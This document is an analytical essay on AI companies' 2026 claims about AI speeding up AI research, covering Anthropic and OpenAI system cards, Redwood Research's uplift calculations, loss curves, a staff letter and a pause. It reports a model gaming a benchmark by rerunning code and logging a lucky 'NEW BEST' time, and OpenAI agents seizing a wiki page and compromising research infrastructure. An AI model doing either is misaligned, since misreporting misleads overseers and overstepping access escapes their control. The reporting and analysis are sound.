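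Anthropic relied less on the survey this time and mostly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety framework and had talked to staff about how they used the model. The company also published examples of the model's mistakes to show its limits. In one, Mythos Preview was asked to make some code run faster. It finished the useful work and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran the same code to get a faster time by chance. It recorded an unusually fast run as "NEW BEST" although its own notes gave a slower typical time.

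Other evidence pointed towards acceleration. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single capability score and divides the score's recent rate of increase by its earlier rate. A ratio of 2 means the score is rising twice as fast as before. For the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic divided the earlier period from the later one.

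Anthropic gave several reasons why this did not mean AI had doubled the pace of research. The people who had made the key advances said in interviews that AI had given them little help. Anthropic called these accounts its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive. It had also investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found the contributions were smaller than people had first thought, or different. It admitted it had checked only the positive claims.

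Anthropic also argued that any acceleration up to that point would have come from earlier models, not Mythos Preview. This is not very reassuring. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, points out in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce an even larger one.

The remaining reason concerned productivity uplift. Technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4. (A few very high answers affect a geometric mean less than they would an ordinary average.) Anthropic wrote that it took this figure seriously, but it estimated that overall progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take an uplift roughly ten times larger.

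That would be an uplift of about 40. The company reasoned that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. It did not publish the calculation. If progress rises with some power of uplift, and an uplift of 40 doubles progress, that power is log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19. An uplift of 4 would then make progress 4^0.19, or about 1.3, times as fast.

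### Redwood Research's calculation

Redwood Research doubted both the fourfold uplift and the claim that it would take ten times more to double progress. Its first complaint was that Anthropic had not explained what "productivity uplift" meant. It could have meant at least four things:

| Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster all staff would have to work, with no AI, to be as useful as they are with it |
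| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times more staff the company would need, with no AI, to be equally useful |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer this week's work would have taken without AI |
| Share of work done by AI | For example, the percentage of lines of code that AI writes |

The same week of work can give very different figures under these definitions. Suppose an engineer uses AI to spend 30 hours on important work that would have taken 60 hours without it, and another 10 hours on tidying up and experimental tools that would have taken 100. Without AI, those 40 hours of work would have taken 160, so current work acceleration is 4. But if the tidying up and the tools have almost no value, an engineer without AI could match the week's valuable output in about 60 hours, so serial acceleration is only about 1.5.

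Having four times as many researchers (a parallel acceleration of 4) helps less than making every researcher four times faster (a serial acceleration of 4), because people on a larger team have to divide up the work and wait for one another.

Redwood Research then calculated what would follow if Anthropic really had a serial acceleration of 4. The first of two steps estimates the speed-up in research progress, such as better algorithms, as *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is the factor by which labour speeds up and *C* is the factor by which computing power for experiments grows. If both double, research goes twice as fast. If labour speeds up fourfold and computing power stays the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.

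The second step accounts for the progress that comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers do not directly increase. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. It therefore estimates that overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓). That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold and far above the 1.3 implied by Anthropic's own claim.

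The result depends heavily on the exponent. Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and its formula then gives:

| Exponent on labour | Overall progress with an uplift of 1.55 | Overall progress with an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast | 5.3 |
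| 0.7 | 1.2 times as fast | 2.1 times as fast | 3.7 |

With the highest exponent, an uplift of 4 would already have met Anthropic's threshold. Even with the lowest, doubling progress would take an uplift of 21, not 40. Redwood Research mentions that a separate model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give a figure of about 8. These calculations are imprecise, and the formula becomes less reliable as the uplift gets very large. But Anthropic was assuming that faster staff contribute much less to progress than either outside group thinks, and it had not explained why.

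Redwood Research did not believe that Anthropic had a fourfold serial acceleration. It guessed, with low confidence, that the figure was about 1.55, and thought well-informed Anthropic staff would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If it came to believe the fourfold figure, it would expect full automation of AI research in about two and a half years instead of five.

Redwood Research therefore thought Anthropic had overestimated both the uplift and how much uplift is needed to double progress. These two disagreements largely cancel out. Redwood Research's uplift estimate of 1.55 implies that overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast, while Anthropic's claims imply about 1.3 times, both well short of a doubling.

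The disagreement will matter more as models improve. Under Redwood Research's central assumptions, Anthropic would cross its threshold at a true uplift of 5.3. If Anthropic expected to cross it only at 40, it could recognise the acceleration much too late. Redwood Research asked the company to publish the survey question, how long people had spent on it, and its leaders' own estimates of the uplift. It also suggested that an independent group could run the same survey at every AI company.

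### When AI builds itself

Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, later published an essay about the same trend for a much wider audience. *When AI builds itself* argues that AI is already accelerating AI development, that recursive self-improvement could come before most institutions are ready, and that the world should have the option to slow or pause development.

The essay reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before early 2025. That figure covers only code for the company's production systems, while the 90% that Anthropic's leaders have cited also includes scripts and experimental code.

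The essay's most striking figure is that Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code as before, but the baseline is not entirely clear. The introduction compares their current output with that of 2021 to 2025, while the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Output was steady until 2024 and rose in 2025, so the two comparisons should give different results. If output in 2025 averaged twice its earlier level, for example, eight times the 2024 figure would be about 6.7 times the average for 2021 to 2025. Anthropic warns that eight is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

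The essay also describes a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This may be the same survey that Anthropic cited in April. The question's wording addresses part of Redwood Research's complaint, since respondents were supposed to leave out work they did only because AI made it easy. In footnotes, Anthropic says that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and cites METR's research. It expects that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than four, but doesn't say by how much.

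Anthropic also tested research judgement. It chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. In 64% of cases, another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's. But on 127 moments when the researcher had done well, models had the better suggestion only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were like the first group and the rest like the second, the model would do better than the researcher about 24% of the time.

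Anthropic gives the 64% figure in the main text and the 20% figure in a footnote, so a reader who skips the notes would come away with a much stronger impression than one who reads them. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* led with the 80% figure and the call for an option to halt development.

Anthropic used some of the same evidence very differently in the essay and in the earlier system card:

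| Evidence | Mythos Preview system card | *When AI builds itself* |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of a fourfold uplift | Too small to double overall progress | Plausible evidence that many staff work several times faster |
| Making test code for training a small model run 52 times faster | Not used in the finding on the threshold | Evidence that Claude is "superhuman" at this part of research |
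| Faster improvement in models | Due to human research, as far as Anthropic could tell | Opening evidence of acceleration, though benchmarks cannot show AI's contribution |

These statements are consistent. A model can be superhuman at speeding up code and still be a poor substitute for a scientist, and staff can work several times faster without doubling the pace of progress. The essay cites Amdahl's law and reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. But someone who read only the essay would probably think Anthropic was much closer to its threshold than someone who read only the system card would.

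### The later system cards and the August risk report

Anthropic kept reaching the same finding as its models improved. In the Mythos 5 system card, it judged that the model was "well below" its human engineers at AI research and that the model's abilities were on the expected trend. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

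In August, Anthropic published another, less reassuring risk report. The company reported signs that research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that seemed more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. Outsiders cannot test such a model, even though it could be speeding up Anthropic's research more than any model they can use.

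The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic believed Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep Anthropic to its public mission, could have demanded an outside review of Anthropic's risk report but had not. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should demand one next time. He also complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections in several places without changing its conclusions.

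On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again found no sustained doubling in the pace of research due to AI. It includes some better evidence than a staff survey, from an internal test called CoBench. A model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. The problems are real ones from the company, and a model can fail them, which was hardly possible on the older tests.

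CoBench measures whether a model could replace staff, not whether research is going faster. Anthropic has other internal measures that track the pace of research and would best settle that question, but it removed many of them from the public version of the August report because they were sensitive. It also warned that these measures lag behind events, so it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration.

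METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR suspected that the model was not capable enough to fully automate or drastically accelerate AI research, though it was uncertain. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. The rest of its evidence came mostly from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

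Anthropic wrote in the September card that it believed using AI had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". That suggests progress would have slowed without AI, perhaps because the easiest improvements had already been made. If research would by now have fallen to half its former pace without AI, but has stayed at that pace with it, then AI would be doubling the speed of research with no visible acceleration. Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace with an earlier one, so a speedup of this kind would not count towards it.

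Whether that is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. The overall pace matters more for judging whether society will have time to adapt, while the comparison with a world without AI is more useful as an early warning that AI is taking over its own development. Anthropic wrote in April that it wanted the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, which is an argument for publishing that comparison too.

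### Why the figures differ

The simplest explanation for the differences between Anthropic's figures is that lines of code, output on a project and overall research progress are different things. The two carbon prices in New York's case against ExxonMobil were also different things. Anthropic usually says which one it is measuring, and it never claimed that an eightfold increase in code meant eight times faster progress.

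Different definitions are only part of the explanation. Anthropic told readers that fourfold uplift was not enough to double progress, but gave them no way to check the claim. It could have published its formula without revealing any research secrets, as Redwood Research did.

Honest uncertainty also explains much of how Anthropic reported its figures. Its best tests stopped being informative just as the question became urgent, and it replaced them with surveys, its staff's impressions and a trend line based on a handful of models. It acknowledged many of these weaknesses and published figures that made its own conclusions look less certain, such as the range of 1.86 to 4.3 for how much improvement had sped up. The tobacco companies never volunteered anything like that. An unsure company might reasonably report that something is speeding up but that it cannot prove AI has doubled the pace.

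The third possibility is that Anthropic fitted the evidence to its audience. The strongest sign is that it checked evidence for crossing the threshold more carefully than evidence against it. In February it followed up only the answers that implied a more capable model. In April it expected more questions to lower the numbers, and it investigated claims that AI had contributed a lot but not claims that it had contributed little. This comes close to failing the one-sided-proof test. But some extra checking of high estimates is sensible, because enthusiastic engineers are probably more likely to exaggerate what AI has done than to understate it, and METR's trials support that suspicion. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by also rechecking a random sample of the low estimates.

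Anthropic put the large figures at the front of the essay and most of the caveats in footnotes. A company trying to impress investors would do the same, but the essay also asks governments to prepare for a possible pause in AI development, which investors might not welcome. A company that wanted to hide acceleration from regulators would have had no reason to publish the essay.

Both the essay and the system card were public, so regulators and investors could read either one. Anthropic later warned both groups, in its share-sale filing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, a more alarming statement than any in the September card. The evidence may have changed in between, or Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted to warn investors of every possible risk.

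Nobody has produced an internal document showing that Anthropic believed research had already doubled in speed while it told the public otherwise. Without one, the private-knowledge test does not support accusing Anthropic of manufacturing doubt. The best place to look would be the redacted measures in the August report, which record what Anthropic knew about the pace of its research when it decided that the threshold had not been met.

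## OpenAI's figures on research acceleration and the calls to slow development

On 6 September 2026, five days after Anthropic again found that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, OpenAI published an account of how AI was changing its work. OpenAI gave far more detail than Anthropic had about what its researchers did each day, but it did not estimate how much faster its research was going overall.

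### What OpenAI counted

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had met a goal it set in autumn 2025, to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defined this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The technology site Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged its own results. The definition is also lenient, because it doesn't limit how much direction the system can need.

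Most of the evidence concerns agents, which are AI programs that carry out a task over many steps.

| Measure | What OpenAI found | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour; before June, they ran for less than one | Agents can run day and night, so one agent per researcher that never stopped would log three workdays a day |
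| Spending | The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 | It measures how much people use agents, not what they achieve |
| Experiments | In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025 | OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly |
| Requests for help | Researchers posted less often in a main internal channel for technical support | Faster troubleshooting removes one bottleneck of many |

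OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. Those tasks may have been harder than average, so the true success rates could be lower.

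OpenAI could easily have omitted the figure on human intervention, which makes the "intern" look less impressive. The figure is consistent with the claim to have met the goal, since human interns also need help, but a system that needs help with a day's work is far from one that can run a research project alone.

OpenAI then sorted the agents' output by type of work. Output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. If people still choose the projects and judge the results, those steps will increasingly limit how fast research can go, as Amdahl's law implies. OpenAI made the same point and added that computing power may also become a tighter limit. It concluded that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research but that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its counts of activity.

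OpenAI was less open about its accidents. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had kept quiet about an incident in which a group of its agents seized control of a page on a German wiki. Evidence of it had emerged a few days before OpenAI published its figures. Investors may like to hear that agents speed up research, but not that they escape supervision. One undisclosed incident is weak evidence that OpenAI shares information selectively, though it is what one would expect from a company with two audiences.

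### The self-improvement thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

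In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement, although OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the company's first Critical rating in cybersecurity but did not mention self-improvement. The overview lists the most important facts about the model's safety, so it would presumably have mentioned a newly crossed threshold, but OpenAI could have removed the doubt by addressing self-improvement in one sentence, as it did in July.

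OpenAI could consistently announce an intern in September after finding in July that its models were below High, because an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer. But the two standards may be closer than they sound. If a workday of agent time were worth a third of an engineer's workday, 3.1 agent-workdays would be worth about one engineer per researcher, which is roughly the High threshold. OpenAI did not say how much an agent-workday is worth, so the September figures don't show how near it was to the threshold.

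More seriously, the Critical threshold could trigger very late. Suppose a generation of progress took 20 weeks in 2024 and now takes four. If OpenAI watched for three months to confirm that the new pace would last, it would build about three more generations in the meantime. Anthropic's threshold, a twofold speed-up, should trigger much earlier than a fivefold one.

The Critical threshold is also hard to measure, because companies decide for themselves what to call a new generation, and no accepted test identifies a superhuman scientist. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold, though it may decide against its own interests. In August, it restricted its researchers' use of Astra on preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. But a company can test fairly directly whether a model finds security flaws, whereas it has to infer the pace of its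 own research from indirect signs.

### What the training-loss data show

OpenAI published a more direct measure of progress in November. Pachocki, its chief scientist, released the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data.

Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased model that OpenAI had included in its chart. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

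Loss fell substantially, from 0.902 for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, according to a Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.5 equally likely continuations to 2.1. At the rate before 2026, a fall of that size would have taken more than six years. The unreleased model had a lower loss, 0.732.

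The sevenfold figure is uncertain because it is based on only 13 models and the steeper line covers only about nine months. Other reasonable fits to the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

Loss falling seven times faster also doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times faster. When the loss began falling faster in early 2026, METR found no matching change in either its own index of AI capabilities or Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's index sped up much earlier, when the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in late 2024. Since then, the best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen steadily by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

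On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested as an explanation that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that doing this better can raise test scores without changing the loss. Techkoll notes that METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less closely than its research reports.

The forum writer gw attributed the jump to ordinary human research and criticised METR for leaving that explanation out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had publicly described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. gw also worried that many people would look at METR's striking chart without reading the details. METR should have mentioned the human-research explanation, although Brockman's remark does not establish how much AI had helped with that research.

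### Testing on the company's own code

OpenAI has a good reason to test its models on its own code. A model can score well on public text by having memorised it, but OpenAI knows that its private code is not on the internet. In remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff called the code their best test of this kind and joked that a model "is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

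But outsiders cannot run the test or check the results. The test also covers only code, so a company that trained its models on more code would probably see this loss fall faster than the loss on ordinary prose. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

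Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raised another possible flaw, which is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, the pieces models read, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total −log *p* for a passage is 90. With 100 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.9, but with 90 longer tokens it is 1.0, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, and progress before 2026 would look too slow. That could exaggerate the ratio between the old and new rates, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokens again.

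The publication date also affects how the data look. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite coming out almost three years apart. If OpenAI had published the curve in 2025, the company would have looked stalled. It published the curve after the line had turned sharply downwards, but it included the flat years, which a purely promotional chart could have left out.

### The staff letter

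By then, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies had already called for ways to slow down. Their statement of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that chief executives and chief scientists were among the signatories. The blogger Simon Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324.

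The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause. Some headlines made it sound more drastic than it was. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

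A company can endorse the letter's request for tools and carry on as before. But the letter is hard to reconcile with a doubt campaign, because in it employees told the government that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Tobacco scientists who thought smoking caused cancer mostly said so in internal memos, and their employers would have been very unlikely to endorse an open letter on the subject.

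The companies say they won't slow down alone because their rivals would overtake them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, even though both would gain if they cooperated. If this is the companies' real reason, they should welcome a limit that binds everyone, but if they only want to look responsible, they should support limits in general and find fault with each specific one.

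### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

When Pachocki published the loss data, he proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. Loss suits this purpose because a company can measure it before the later, possibly riskier stages of training.

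Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan, its chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he gave three reasons why loss would make a poor limit.

Loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they learn from rewards. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit set between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

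AI companies could also make their loss look worse than it is, and a regulatory limit on loss would for the first time give them a strong reason to do so. 机器之心 lists some methods Kaplan described, such as changing how training ends or letting the format of the test text drift away from the format the model was trained on. Customers would not notice, because they never see the loss, whereas a company that wanted a low capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie. "Light" cigarettes similarly scored well on the official tar test while smokers inhaled much the same smoke.

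Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to seek high scores by improper means. As evidence, he cited an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which the larger models misbehaved less. He called the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most aware it was being tested.

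These objections are reasonable, and Kaplan also proposed an alternative, which was to use loss as an early warning alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's best released model scores slightly higher than OpenAI's on the capability index, so a limit on capability could well restrict Anthropic first. But neither company has yet committed to a numerical limit, and a long technical argument over the right measure would delay limits as effectively as opposition to them.

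### Amodei's essays and the six-week delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in a September essay, "We must pace the frontier". In a sequel on 30 November, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. He called stopping development altogether "infeasible and undesirable" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

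Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long each measure would delay AI progress. The six-week delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. A 14-day waiting period would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept applying it, and one of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. These are median results from a very uncertain model. The AI Futures Project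 wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

The six-week delay gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. OpenAI's data from the summer show the same effect. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

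In August, OpenAI restricted work only on Astra-class models. Over the following week, computing for those models fell by 59.2%, but computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI sensibly concluded that any plan to slow AI has to deal with where the spare computing power goes.

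Outsiders also can't easily verify a delay. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one group of models and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. Neither had evidence about what Anthropic was doing, which is a good argument for the evaluators that Amodei wants inside the companies.

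### What companies lose and gain by publishing

Publishing these figures puts OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage, since competitors can see how far behind or ahead they are. It could also bring stricter regulation. OpenAI said the law should require companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

In an even more awkward admission, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, the threshold for a frontier model under California and New York law. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would have kept quiet about this, but Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower.

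Neither OpenAI's September figures nor its loss curve triggered any duty under the company's own framework, so the disclosures do not show what OpenAI would do if the framework required it to stop. They fit the expectation that AI companies will advertise acceleration while regulation is weak, and some critics regard even the warnings as marketing.

Companies can also gain allies, staff and influence by publishing. METR's Ajeya Cotra praised OpenAI for releasing the loss data, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, which Anthropic did within a week. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz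 (2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that hurts its own interests.

A company that publishes first may also get to choose the measure that regulators adopt. If every company has to slow down together, those in front keep their lead, so they can sincerely support shared limits and also profit from them.

The makers of CFCs are a closer precedent than the cigarette companies, which never asked for limits on smoking, or Exxon, which published climate research without asking governments to limit oil. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, spent years disputing the evidence that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, but in 1986 it publicly supported international limits, a year before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. A treaty would put DuPont's foreign competitors under the same rules, and the company was well placed to sell substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic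 would also want their competitors to face the same limits, but they have no substitute to sell in place of a more capable model.

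## The argument that AI companies exaggerate danger and progress

Some critics regard AI companies' calls for restraint as a sales technique. In their view, cigarette makers denied a real danger, whereas AI companies advertise a remote or imaginary one because it makes their products look powerful.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that follows automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril argues that industries since the Plaza Hotel meeting of 1953 have answered unwelcome science by asking for more research, whereas AI executives direct attention to threats that may never arrive, such as the end of civilisation. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, had complained that some critics spread the companies' hype for them by taking their boasts at face value and then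 describing how terrible the results will be. He called this "criti-hype". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and blames the AI industry itself for the story that AI could destroy humanity.

For the argument to hold, talk of danger must benefit AI companies by bringing in money, distracting people from harm that AI already does, or winning the companies rules that suit them. The companies must also describe more danger, or faster progress, than they believe in. Showing that they benefit is not enough, because a company can profit from a sincere warning.

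### Whether danger sells

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, thinks warnings about AI help to sell it whether or not anyone intends them to. Investors have paid enormous sums for AI companies and want to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history. Fear could attract their money because a product capable of wiping out civilisation can presumably also do ordinary office work.

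This is plausible because AI's usefulness and its danger often come from the same ability. A model that finds security flaws can help a company fix them or an attacker exploit them. Nuclear power is different, since a greater risk of meltdown doesn't make a reactor more useful. That may be why the nuclear industry has, as Kayser-Bril points out, always played down its risks.

But companies seem to advertise AI to the public as a convenience. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In some, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. If talk of danger helps companies sell anything, it is more likely to be shares than products. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise says that stories about rogue AI impress investors.

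Companies can also gain from vague language without mentioning danger. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, observes that people once used "machine learning" for what computers could already do and "artificial intelligence" for what computers could not yet do. Since about 2022, "AI" has covered both. Karpf gives the example of a journalist who tried to live for 48 hours without AI and gave up email because Gmail uses machine learning to filter spam. Readers of such a story may assume the companies' future products will be as reliable as spam filters.

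A company can even promote its future progress by playing down its recent progress. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. His forecast turned out well, though it sounds like a sales pitch.

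### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share sale offers a better test, because the company had to describe itself in writing to prospective investors. It submitted a confidential draft of its filing on 1 June 2026, announced the submission that day (Anthropic, 2026), and made the filing public on 26 October. Many of the year's loudest warnings came between those dates, including the staff letter and Dario Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and a cynic would say they were timed to help the sale.

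Anthropic had no need to exaggerate its growth. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's S-1 filing, gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. According to press coverage collected in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), the company also reported a loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising value.

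The financial results in the original filing stopped at the end of June, and some people accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought 26 days was too short to prepare full third-quarter accounts and expected them in the next version. Anthropic published them a week after the original filing, well before it sold any shares. The new figures imply that revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47% from the second to the third. A company determined to exaggerate its progress would have preferred to sell its shares before investors saw this slowdown.

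About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 describe risks. The most quoted sentence mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts this among perhaps the wildest disclosures ever made by a company going public. Mowshowitz, however, thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

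Both reactions make sense, because the sentence is startling for a share prospectus but mild for Anthropic. As quoted in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), it says only that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about what sufficiently advanced AI could do without appropriate safeguards. Amodei, the company's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If Anthropic were using fear to attract investors, one would expect its warnings to be strongest in the document written for them. They were weaker there than in Amodei's public remarks, though lawyers write prospectuses and tend to tone down the language.

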